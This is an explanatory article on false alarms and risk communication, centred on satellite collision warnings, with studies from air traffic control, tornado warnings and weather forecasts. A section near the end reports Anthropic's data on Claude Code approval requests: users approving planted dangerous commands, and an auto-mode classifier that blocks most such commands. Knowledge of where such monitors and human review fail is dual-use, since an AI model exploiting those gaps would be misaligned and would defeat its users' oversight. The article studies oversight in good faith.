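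Morris and colleagues also give a figure of 32 percent for the Hubble Space Telescope, but it measures something different. They imagined that Hubble could maneuver, and took the latest message available one day before each closest approach from 2021 to 2024. When they replaced every Pc above 10⁻⁴ with 3.1 × 10⁻⁶, the value they assumed a maneuver would leave, the combined Pc fell by 32 percent. So about a third of Hubble's computed risk came from conjunctions above the threshold. The figure depends on which objects passed Hubble in those years, and one conjunction with a very high Pc could have changed it a lot. COMSPOC modeled the whole population of objects in low orbit, so its result doesn't depend on one satellite's history.

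Oltrogge told SpaceNews that Starlink's approach is effective, given the lack of collisions. Even one year without a collision would be strong evidence for this if the fleet would otherwise have had ten a year. But that estimate comes from adding up Pc values, and if the true rate is much lower, the fleet might have had none even without maneuvers.

### What a fixed threshold hides

An operator who checks only whether Pc is above 10⁻⁴ can't tell whether the data are accurate enough for that threshold. Alfano and colleagues calculated how accurate the data must be for different thresholds. For a combined radius of 1 meter, with the uncertainty three times as wide in one direction as in the other, a threshold of 10⁻⁴ requires each object's standard deviation in the wider direction to be at most 53 meters. If the data are worse, every conjunction that reaches the threshold is in the dilution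 region. For a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁴, the limit is 24 meters. An operator who raises the threshold to avoid unnecessary maneuvers therefore needs more accurate data.

A fixed threshold also ignores how much debris a collision would produce. *Collision Avoidance Decision Making Based on Risk and Consequence Metrics* (Ramirez, Arias and colleagues, 2026) criticizes current practice for this and proposes a decision model that includes the consequences. The model counts both the lost satellite and the maneuvers other operators would later need to make to avoid the fragments, so the threshold is lower when a collision would produce more debris. The paper also proposes using the consequences to decide which conjunction to deal with first when several need a maneuver at once.

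The model compares moving and staying put with a third choice, waiting until the last chance to decide. In the notation of the cost-loss rule, waiting costs an average of

W + E[min(C, p′L)],

where W is the cost of the delay, including any extra propellant for a later maneuver, p′ is the Pc at the last chance to decide, and E means the average over its possible values. Waiting is the best choice when this is less than both C and pL, but a threshold on Pc alone takes no account of how far Pc might move before the deadline.

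How well a threshold works also depends on when the operator decides. Most of the low-orbit operators in the survey prefer to maneuver about 72 hours before closest approach, but one prefers about 6 hours. Suppose S/R is 100 at 72 hours and 20 at 6 hours. A threshold of 10⁻⁴ would catch no direct collision courses at 72 hours and 92 percent of them at 6 hours. To catch 92 percent at 72 hours, an operator would need a threshold of 4 × 10⁻⁶ and would have to maneuver 25 times as often as at 6 hours.

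## Why people stop responding to warnings

With a maneuver threshold of 10⁻⁴ and fairly good tracking data, an operator moves a satellite about 2,200 times for every collision she prevents. Almost all of those maneuvers respond to false alarms, warnings about collisions that would not have happened. When an event is this rare, most warnings about it will be false unless the warning system is extraordinarily accurate.

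### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of bad cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of good ones, and 1 case in 10,000 is bad. In a million cases, the results would be:

| | Bad cases | Good cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| No warning | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 warnings are right, or about 1 percent. If b is the base rate, s the share of bad cases that the detector catches, and f the share of good cases that it wrongly flags, the share of warnings that are right is

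sb / [sb + f(1 − b)].

Catching the last 1 percent of bad cases would hardly change this share. Reducing f changes it a lot, as the next table shows for a detector that catches 99 percent of bad cases:

| Base rate | Flags 1% of good cases | Flags 0.1% | Flags 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% right | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

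The false alarm rate, which is the share of good cases that get a warning, is easy to confuse with the false alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that are false. In the first example, the rate is 1 percent and the ratio is 99 percent. Studies of tornado warnings usually report the ratio.

Even with a ratio of 99 percent, the warnings are very informative. A case with a warning is about 9,700 times as likely to be bad as one without.

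### Reasonable discounting and fatigue

Under the cost-loss rule, an operator should act on a warning when the chance that it is right exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. Suppose warnings are right 1 percent of the time. If a maneuver costs $20,000 and the satellite is worth $100 million, 1 percent is 50 times the threshold, and the operator should move the satellite every time. But if checking a warning takes a minute and a missed problem would take only an hour to repair, she should ignore the warnings, because each check would save an average of 36 seconds.

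Ignoring warnings that don't deserve a response is reasonable discounting. Alert fatigue is a weaker or slower response to warnings after many have proved false or irrelevant, and it does harm when people also respond less to warnings that deserve a response. The share of warnings people ignore doesn't show which is happening, because someone who ignores 95 percent of them may be responding to the right 5 percent. To detect fatigue, a researcher has to know which warnings were true, or plant one that clearly deserves a response, and then test whether people respond less to such warnings after many false alarms than after few.

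Operators can't easily learn from experience how much to discount warnings. If 1 percent of warnings are right, there is a 13 percent chance that 200 in a row will be false. At the rate given above, an analyst whose satellites make ten avoidance maneuvers a year would have to work for 220 years, on average, to prevent one collision. If she ignored every warning, she would probably still have no collisions during her career. If she did prevent one, she would probably not know which maneuver had done it, because the satellite would no longer be on its original path.

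### Evidence from satellite operators

Moriba Jah of the University of Texas at Austin writes in Aerospace America that some satellite operators choose not to move when they receive a collision warning. He says this is partly because nothing bad has happened to them so far. He also thinks that false positives desensitize operators, but he offers no data on this. Some of the operators may be right to stay put. Jah is writing about warnings with a collision probability of at least 1 in 1,000. For an operator who counts only her own loss, a $20,000 maneuver to protect a $1 million satellite is worthwhile only if the probability is above 1 in 50.

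Intelsat, which operates communications satellites in geostationary orbit, made the best-known complaint about false alarms. SpaceNews reported that the company studied the warnings it received from the US military in September 2011 and found that most were false alarms. The military's system could not automatically process the precise orbits that operators calculate for their own satellites. After each warning, the operator sent in its data for a second analysis, which took time even if no maneuver followed. Tobias Nassif, the Intelsat executive who described the study, was also a director of the Space Data Association, which was proposing to combine the military's data with the operators'.

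Chan's *Current State of Conjunction Monitoring for Satellite Operators and the Steps Forward* gives Intelsat's figures for 75 satellites over 12 months. The military's tracking data alone indicated 175 conjunctions. Using Intelsat's own orbit data for its satellites reduced the number to 25, and Intelsat maneuvered five times. If the 25 were all among the original 175, better data ruled out six of every seven warnings.

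Intelsat's better data usually showed that the close approach predicted in these warnings was itself a mistake. That made the warnings false in a stricter sense than most collision warnings, since a Pc of 1 in 1,000 can be correct even when the objects miss each other. Chan complains about the extra work but does not report that analysts began to ignore the warnings. Being able to check each warning may have kept the analysts from giving up on all of them.

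The most direct argument that satellite operators suffer from alert fatigue is a conference abstract. In *Alarm Fatigue as an Operational Safety Concern for Space Traffic Controllers*, Wiley, Roy and Anderson (2020) reviewed the literature on conjunction warnings and on alarm fatigue in other fields, including medicine, where they say alarm fatigue is very common. They concluded that satellite operators are highly likely to develop it because false alarms are frequent and missing a true one would be disastrous. They did not measure any operator's response. They also count a warning as "irrelevant" or "false" if the operator chooses not to respond, so an operator who wrongly ignored a serious warning would add to the number of false alarms.

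No published experiment seems to have tested whether operators respond less to collision warnings after many false ones. In *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operations Human-Computer Interaction Technologies*, Heinrich, McAndrew and Pretty (2021) found so little research on boredom, complacency, habituation and vigilance in satellite operations that they called for more. In the closest thing to an experiment, Ravi, Frueh and colleagues gave one analyst from each of five organizations the messages for 30 high-risk conjunctions and asked for a decision on each (*Comparative Analysis of Collision Avoidance Decision-Making Across Organizations*).

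The analysts sometimes decided against a maneuver in a high-risk case because there was still plenty of time. In the records of a real operation, that decision might look like an ignored warning. But all 30 conjunctions were high-risk, so the analysts did not have to pick them out from hundreds of harmless ones, and the comparison can't show the effects of fatigue. Ravi and colleagues also worked on a machine-learning model trained on 200 decisions by an analyst team at DLR. If analysts are fatigued when they make such decisions, a model that imitates them well will reproduce the effects of that fatigue.

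Tiredness can also make an operator miss a warning, however accurate the earlier ones were. *Human Factors for Space Operators* (Stilwell, Quakenbush and colleagues, 2025) applies research on air traffic control to people who monitor satellites around the clock. Performance declines the longer someone does the same task, and monotonous or partly automated tasks cause more mental fatigue than intense ones. During the Second World War, radar operators became less likely to detect a signal the longer they were on watch. People who sleep at night are also least alert at roughly three to five in the morning and again in the afternoon. Shorter watches could reduce the fatigue caused by monotony, but fewer false alarms might not, because operators would have even less to do on a quiet shift.

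### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers receive conflict alerts when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues expected false alerts to cause a "cry wolf" effect, in which controllers ignore true alerts or respond late to alerts in general. They wrote that false alarms were already known to cause this behavior in health care and systems monitoring.

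One study examined aircraft tracks and controllers' responses around 495 real-world alerts, of which 45 percent were false. Control centers with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but the study found no evidence that their controllers ignored true alerts or responded more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a conference version covering 497 alerts at five facilities, found that a higher share of false alerts was not associated with more cases of aircraft getting too close.

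This is good evidence against a large cry-wolf effect among controllers when about half of the alerts are true, but five facilities are too few to rule out a small one. Controllers follow the aircraft on their own screens and can judge many conflicts for themselves, while a satellite operator usually has no independent view of the debris.

Other studies show why the number of ignored alerts is a poor measure of fatigue. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts examined, but many of those alerts were very brief. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts at en-route centers were nuisances, as were 91 percent of low-altitude warnings. They based these estimates partly on how often and when controllers responded,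 so the estimates are not independent evidence that the controllers were right not to respond.

In some systems, a far larger share of alerts is false than in the one Wickens and colleagues studied. In West African upper airspace, experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024). Controllers got a genuine alert about once every five or six months. This system is close to the detector that is right 1 percent of the time. Controllers who cope well when half of their alerts are false may not cope when nearly all are.

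### Tornado warnings

About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, and researchers disagree about whether this makes people less likely to take shelter. Simmons and Sutter found a large effect in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), using data on tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. A one-standard-deviation increase in an area's false alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and injuries by 14 to 32 percent. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

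Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe what people did when they heard a warning. Their model controlled for other factors but may have missed some. For example, places where tornadoes are hard to forecast could have both more false alarms and less useful warnings about real tornadoes.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households soon after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. They completed 804 interviews, with a response rate of 11 percent. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. For each ten-point rise in the ratio, the odds of acting fell by about 18 percent. If 70 percent of people would otherwise have acted, that drop in the odds would reduce the share to about 66 percent. The odds of taking shelter instead of doing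 nothing fell more, by about 39 percent.

The result is statistically significant (p = 0.003), but the evidence is weaker than it looks because everyone interviewed about the same event lived in the same county and had the same false alarm ratio. The 804 interviews therefore provide only about 17 different false alarm ratios to compare, and a few unusual counties could have produced the pattern.

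*Cry Wolf Effect?*, by Lim, Liu and Egnoto, found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States in 2016. The county false alarm ratio, which averaged about 87 percent, did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. Low statistical power doesn't seem to explain the difference from the earlier study. The paper's p-values imply that a ten-point rise in the ratio would change the odds of acting by between −3 and +15 percent in one pair of surveys and between −6 and +13 percent in the other, and neither range includes a fall of 18 percent.

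In both studies, people greatly underestimated how many warnings were false. Among the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed, 65 percent rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although most of the areas had false alarm ratios above 50 percent. In the southeastern surveys, the average guess was 39 percent. People who don't know how often warnings are false can't discount them in proportion, so if false alarms did reduce sheltering in the first study, they must have done so without people knowing the actual ratio.

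The southeastern surveys suggest that people may not resent false alarms about tornadoes. Respondents reported more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning. Fifty-eight percent agreed that false alarms make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38 percent agreed that false alarms make them second-guess future warnings. These answers are weak evidence of how people will behave. The warnings were also infrequent, with about 13 in five years in the average respondent's county. A person can take two or three warnings a year seriously even if most are false, but can't do the same with a hundred a day.

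### Compliance and reliance

A warning system affects people's behavior even when it is silent. Compliance means acting on a warning, and reliance means relaxing when there isn't one. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, while misses mainly reduce reliance, because people who know the system misses real dangers have a reason to keep checking for themselves.

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) tested how false alerts affect student pilots. The pilots watched for conflicts with other aircraft while doing another task. As the alerting system gave more false alerts, they complied with it less, but their performance on the other task improved. It may have improved because a system with a lower alert threshold gives more false alerts but misses fewer conflicts, so the pilots could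 spend less time looking for traffic themselves.

Compliance and reliance can also move in opposite directions. In the study of real conflict alerts, controllers relied more on the system but complied with it less when the two aircraft's paths made a conflict hard to visualize. They may have depended on the software to notice such conflicts but hesitated to act on an alert they could not confirm.

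Missed close approaches can lead to more false alarms for satellite operators. Chan describes a satellite with electric thrusters that maneuvered several times a day. The military's data predicted that it would pass more than 10 kilometers from an inactive satellite. When Intelsat combined its own orbit data for the maneuvering satellite with the military's data for the inactive one, the predicted distance was 600 meters. According to Chan, most operators widen their alert criteria to reduce the risk of missing a case like this, which gives them more false alarms to analyze.

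People find it very hard to learn from experience how much to rely on a detector of rare events. In the example at the start, only 1 in 990,000 cases without a warning is bad. If the detector caught only half of the bad cases instead of 99 percent, that would rise to about 1 in 20,000. An overseer who handled 20 cases a day would wait almost three years, on average, to see this weaker detector miss a bad case. Even a broken detector that never gave a warning would seem right in 9,999 cases out of 10,000.

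### Approval requests from coding agents

Anthropic's AI coding agent, Claude Code, can run commands on a user's computer, including some that could delete data or send it to the wrong place. It can ask the user to approve commands before it runs them. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks this high rate suggests that many users are clicking by reflex.

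The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this. If 99 of every 100 commands are safe, a perfectly careful user would approve 99 percent of them, which is more than the actual rate of 97 percent. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to refuse some things, but a user may reject a safe plan because she wants a different one.

Many users have also reduced how often they are asked for approval. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests turned off. These users chose to give up the chance to review commands, perhaps because they had decided that the inconvenience of the interruptions outweighed the risk.

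Anthropic also tested how people respond to a request that they should refuse. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

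Fatigue may explain the fall from 17 to 5 percent, but Anthropic does not say that it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. Testers who approved everything quickly may have reached 50 requests more often than careful ones. About 83 percent approved the command even early in a session, so fatigue built up during the session can't be the main reason they approved it. Some testers may have brought a habit of approving requests from their normal work, failed to recognize the danger, or cared less because the code was not their own. Anthropic was also testing its own product and used the results to justify a new default.

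Under that default, called auto mode, a classifier checks each command and blocks those it labels dangerous. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89 percent. The testers refused six of the commands it allowed, so adding human review of every command would have raised the total only to 943.

A classifier can also make human review more manageable by reducing the number of requests. Suppose that 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the classifier catches 89 percent of dangerous commands but wrongly blocks 1 percent of safe ones. (The 1 in 1,000 and 1 percent figures are invented.) If the classifier sent every blocked command to the user, she would get about 11 requests per 1,000 commands, and about 1 in 12 would be dangerous. Without it, she would get 1,000 requests, and one would be dangerous. In practice, when the classifier blocks a command, Claude usually looks for a safer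 way to do the task. It returns to manual approvals if the classifier blocks three commands in a row or 20 in a session.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Because auto mode was still optional, the two groups may have differed in their users or tasks.

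Auto mode replaces a compliance problem with a reliance problem. Users no longer have to stay alert through hundreds of approval requests, but a dangerous command that the classifier misses will run without their approval. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems.

### More warnings than people can handle

People may also fail to respond because there are too many warnings, even if they take each one seriously. ESA's *Low Earth orbits are getting crowded* (2022) predicts that as the number of alerts grows, satellite operators will be unable to respond to all of them manually. DLR describes the same pressure on operators who rely on analysts.

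A backlog can build up even when every warning is true. Suppose an AI system finds 50 real flaws a week in a piece of software, and the people who maintain it can fix 10 (these figures are invented). After a year, 2,080 flaws will be waiting. If the maintainers fix flaws in the order they arrive, one reported then will wait four years. The maintainers would leave most reports unanswered, as fatigued people do, but more accurate reports would not help because every report is already true.

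Sorting the reports would help. If 5 of the 50 flaws each week are serious, and the reports make clear which ones, the maintainers can fix those 5 and 5 others. If 50 false reports also arrived each week, and ruling one out took a tenth as long as fixing a flaw, they would take up half of the maintainers' time and leave just enough to fix the 5 serious flaws.

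## How people misread stated probabilities

An operator can give every warning her full attention and still make a bad decision because she misunderstands the probability in it. Most research on such mistakes uses weather forecasts, climate reports and small bets, and most participants had no special training.

### What the percentage refers to

A probability for a single event doesn't specify its reference class, the group of cases it describes. In fall 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in five cities what a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow means (*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, 2005). The choices were rain in 30 percent of the region, for 30 percent of the time, or on 30 percent of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose it, but only a fifth to a third of the people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens did.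 The most common answer in all four European cities was that it would rain for 30 percent of the time.

Dutch forecasts had included probabilities since 1975, yet most people in Amsterdam still misinterpreted them. Some people in New York and Berlin thought a 30 percent chance of rain meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. Begley reports that Susan Joslyn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, concluded that only about half of the population understands a chance of rain correctly after she and her colleagues questioned 450 college students.

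The mistake can matter a lot in medicine. Gigerenzer and colleagues tell of a psychiatrist who warned patients that Prozac carried a 30 to 50 percent chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought something would go wrong in 30 to 50 percent of their own sexual encounters. With rain, the mistake hardly affected what people said they would do. On average, those who chose the correct answer said they would take an umbrella at a 56 percent chance of rain, compared with 54 percent for those who chose "time" and 51 percent for those who chose "region".

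A collision probability (Pc) is the fraction of passes that would end in collision, where the reference class is all passes with the same estimated miss distance and uncertainty. An operator who thinks it covers a whole day will underestimate the danger from two satellites that meet four times in five hours. An operator who expects to miss only 1 in 10,000 collisions by using a maneuver threshold of 1 in 10,000 makes a similar mistake, because the threshold applies to the risk of each pass.

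### Reading a forecast as a yes or a no

People who take a 30 percent chance of rain to mean that it will rain 30 percent of the time mistake an uncertain forecast for a certain one. They expect rain and wonder only how long it will last. Journalists sometimes remove the uncertainty too. An Italian meteorologist told Gigerenzer and colleagues that when forecasters supply percentages, the Italian media turn them into "it will rain or it will not rain".

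But people can also read uncertainty into a forecast that doesn't state any. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, had students play a game in which they decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Some saw only a predicted temperature. Taking it literally would have meant salting only when it was 32°F (0°C) or lower. Of the 71 students in this group, 21 reported using a temperature cutoff, and their cutoffs averaged about 34°F. These 21 had apparently allowed for the forecast being a couple of degrees off.

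A maneuver threshold is meant to turn Pc into a yes or a no, because operators must either move the satellite or leave it where it is. But they may also start to read "below the threshold" as "the objects will miss". When the data are poor, that belief could keep them from asking for more tracking.

### Judging a forecast by what happened

Events with a calibrated probability of 20 percent happen one time in five. Jenkins, Harris and Lark point out in *When unlikely outcomes occur* that people may call the forecast wrong each time such an event happens. Their experiments suggested that forecasters then lose less credibility if they said "20 percent" than if they said "unlikely".

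Collins and Mandel (2019) tested this in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, first with 258 online participants and then with 601 more. Participants imagined not buying a stock because a financial adviser had called a large rise "unlikely" or given it "about a 20% chance" (25% in the second experiment). When the stock rose anyway, they rated the adviser who had used a number as more credible, by 0.8 to 1 standard deviations, which matched the earlier result. But when the stock fell, they rated the adviser who had said "unlikely" as more credible, by 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations. When the adviser had called a rise likely, the choice between words and numbers made no difference.

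Collins and Mandel think people treat forecasts as advice. "Unlikely" sounds like a suggestion not to buy, so the adviser gets the credit or blame for the outcome, while "a 20 percent chance" is more ambiguous as advice. In the second experiment, a forecast's numerical accuracy no longer predicted the adviser's credibility after controlling for whether clear advice had turned out well. A collision warning above the maneuver threshold amounts to clear advice to move. If operators judge warnings as these participants judged the adviser, the warning system will lose credibility every time later tracking shows a wide miss, even if every collision probability was correct.

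A single outcome is still some evidence about a forecast, but how much depends on what happened. Suppose one analyst gives a conjunction a Pc of 1 in 10,000 and another gives it 1 in 100. A miss raises the odds that the first analyst is right by a factor of only 0.9999/0.99, or about 1.01, while a collision raises the odds that the second is right by a factor of 100. An operator should therefore learn almost nothing from a miss, but a collision after a very low Pc, like the one calculated for Iridium 33 without its last two burns, is a good reason to suspect the calculation.

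### Rare events that people read about and rare events they live through

An operator who treats every small probability as zero will ignore warnings that justify a maneuver, while one who is alarmed by every small probability will make maneuvers that do more harm than good. People make both mistakes, and which one they make depends partly on how they learned about the risk.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 Israeli students choices between pairs of gambles for small amounts of real money. Half of the students read a description of the odds. The others saw two buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before choosing one to play for money. In this table, the first option is always slightly better on average:

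| First option | Second option | Chose the first after reading the odds | Chose the first after pressing buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
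| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The third row has the same structure as an operator's decision. Paying 3 to avoid a possible loss of 32 is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 3/32, or 9.4 percent. Here it was 10 percent. Most students who read the odds paid, but most who learned them by pressing buttons did not. Only 25 students in each group faced each choice, but all six differences went in the direction Hertwig and colleagues had predicted, and five were statistically significant.

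The students who read the odds behaved roughly as prospect theory, a leading account of risky choice, would predict. Under this theory, people act as if a small probability they have read about were larger than it is. The other students did the opposite partly because they saw so few outcomes, pressing the buttons about 15 times per problem, or about seven times per option. In a small sample, a rare event is more likely to turn up too seldom than too often. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10 percent chance of some event, about 392 will see it fewer than the expected two times, and about 323 will see it more often. In the experiment, 78 percent of the students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that people also give too much weight to the latest outcomes.

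Critics replied that people might weigh what they saw correctly and underweight rare events only because their samples happened to include too few of them. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that unlucky samples don't explain all of the underweighting. The dispute matters little for collision warnings, because even an operator's whole career is a small sample.

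Suppose that 100 operators each see 5,000 warnings with a Pc of exactly 1 in 10,000, and that nobody ever maneuvers. About 61 will never see a collision, and from experience alone they would conclude that the risk is zero. The other 39 will see at least one, which is at least twice the stated rate, and may become too cautious. The same thing happened on a small scale in the experiment. Students chose the option with a rare prize 23 percent of the time if they had seen the prize less often than expected, and 58 percent of the time otherwise.

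The 61 operators have learned much less than they may think. If every pass has a Pc of 1 in 10,000 and those probabilities are right, the chance of 5,000 harmless passes in a row is still 61 percent. An operator who began with even odds between the probabilities being right and there being no risk at all should still see a 38 percent chance that the probabilities are right. Most real warnings have a Pc far below 1 in 10,000, so her experience should change her mind even less.

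Hertwig and colleagues think a similar difference may lead parents and doctors to disagree about a vaccine. Parents read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after it, while few doctors have ever seen a case. Veteran operators and newcomers who know only the statistics may disagree for the same reason. But no event in the experiment was rarer than 1 in 40, and the students who pressed buttons weren't told the odds, whereas an operator sees both a stated Pc and a long run of harmless outcomes.

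### Weather decisions with a stated probability

Players of the road-salting game were in that position too, since they saw after each decision whether the roads had frozen. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) reports results from the game, and LeClerc's dissertation gives the details. Salting the roads cost $1,000 in game money, and leaving them unsalted cost $6,000 if they froze, so the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17 percent. Each of the 304 students played 120 nights and could win a few real dollars.

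One group saw a temperature alone. The others also saw a probability ("a 20% chance"), a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this") or a computer's advice on whether to salt, which followed the best policy. LeClerc counted an unsalted night as $6,000 times the probability of freezing, so that luck would not affect the results. Adding the students' average shortfall to the cost of the best policy gives these costs per night:

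| What the students saw | More accurate forecasts | Less accurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and probability | $1,015 | $1,355 |
| Temperature and frequency | $1,013 | $1,320 |
| Temperature and advice | $1,051 | $1,459 |
| Temperature only | $1,064 | $1,521 |
| *Salting every night* | *$1,000* | *$1,000* |
| *Best policy* | *$924* | *$1,000* |

Students given a probability or a frequency did better than those given only a temperature, and their decisions worsened less when the forecasts became less accurate. They also trusted the forecasts more. But on average every group would have saved money by ignoring the forecasts and salting every night. The table covers students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Among those who saw the less accurate ones first, the probability did not significantly help, even after the forecasts improved.

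The students' main mistake was to salt too rarely. When the chance of freezing was between 17 and 23 percent, students who saw a probability left the roads unsalted 65 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for those who saw only a temperature. LeClerc suggests that they underweighted freezing because they seldom saw it happen. They may also have set the wrong threshold. The probability cutoffs that students reported averaged about 31 percent. Only 2 of the 155 students who saw a probability or a frequency said they had compared the cost of salting with the penalty. An operator whose organization has already set a threshold is less likely to make that mistake.

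The advice was meant to solve this problem, but students gave up on it after only three nights, on average. Almost 60 percent of the recommendations to salt came before nights without a freeze. In a later experiment with a $5,000 penalty, LeClerc gave some students both the advice and the probability. Their average cost was $1,002 a night, compared with $1,052 for students given only the advice and $1,084 for those given only a temperature. They also followed the advice more closely, perhaps because a recommendation to salt looks less like an error after a mild night if it came with a 25 percent chance of freezing.

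### Frequencies and dots

In LeClerc's game, "20 out of 100 days like this" worked about as well as "a 20% chance". Each group he compared had fewer than 40 students, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. LeClerc suggests that people already think of a weather forecast as one of many similar ones, so they learned little from the frequency. Frequencies could help more when the reference class is less obvious. The psychiatrist's patients, for example, seemed more at ease once he told them how many patients out of ten had the problem.

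The experiment also leaves out the main use of natural frequencies, which are counts that start from the whole group of cases and so include the base rate. For example, the earlier count of 99 correct warnings out of 10,098 makes it easy to see that about 1 warning in 100 is right, which is hard to see from the detector's error rates. Students deciding about salt didn't have to work out the chance of freezing, because the forecast already gave it.

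A dot display shows the same counts as a grid of dots with some colored in. It works well for 20 in 100 but badly for most collision probabilities. With one dot per millimeter, a Pc of 1 in 10,000 is a single colored dot in a square 10 centimeters wide. At SpaceX's threshold of 3 × 10⁻⁷, the square would be about 1.8 meters wide.

### What readers understand by "unlikely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, expresses probabilities in words that it defines with numbers. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers from a university community to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and estimate the probability that its authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also open a table of definitions, and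 some saw a range of numbers next to each word. These are the median estimates:

| Term | IPCC's definition | Without numbers in the sentence | With numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |

When a sentence used only words, the typical reader gave "very unlikely" and "unlikely" the same probability. Being able to look up the definitions helped only slightly. When the sentence also included numbers, the share of estimates outside the IPCC's range fell from 53 to 41 percent.

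Some of the sentences were confusing, such as one saying it was very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". A reader who missed the "not" would give a high probability. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic difference between sentences that used the same term, so double negatives probably don't explain the result for "very unlikely". In Collins and Mandel's second experiment, the online participants read a simple sentence about a stock and put "unlikely" at 48 percent on average.

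Budescu and colleagues later repeated the study in 24 countries. Most people took "very likely" to mean about 70 percent, and adding numbers doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms, according to Fordham University. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported that even then, only 40 percent of readers gave answers that matched the definitions. Budescu told them that some people may have mixed in their own views about the climate.

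Words like these are even less useful for satellite operators. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1 percent. It would apply both to a Pc of 1 in 1,000, at which most operators would move the satellite, and to a Pc of 1 in a billion.

### Ranges, caveats and trust

Experts often fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, some also saw a range, and some were instead told in words that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 for the figure alone,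 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the verbal statement.

Across the first four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.55. A range had practically no effect on trust in the source. The fifth experiment ran on the BBC News website, where some readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9 percent and others also saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Those who saw the range thought the figure was slightly less certain but did not trust it significantly less. Adding only the word "estimated" before a number had no detectable effect on how uncertain people thought the number was.

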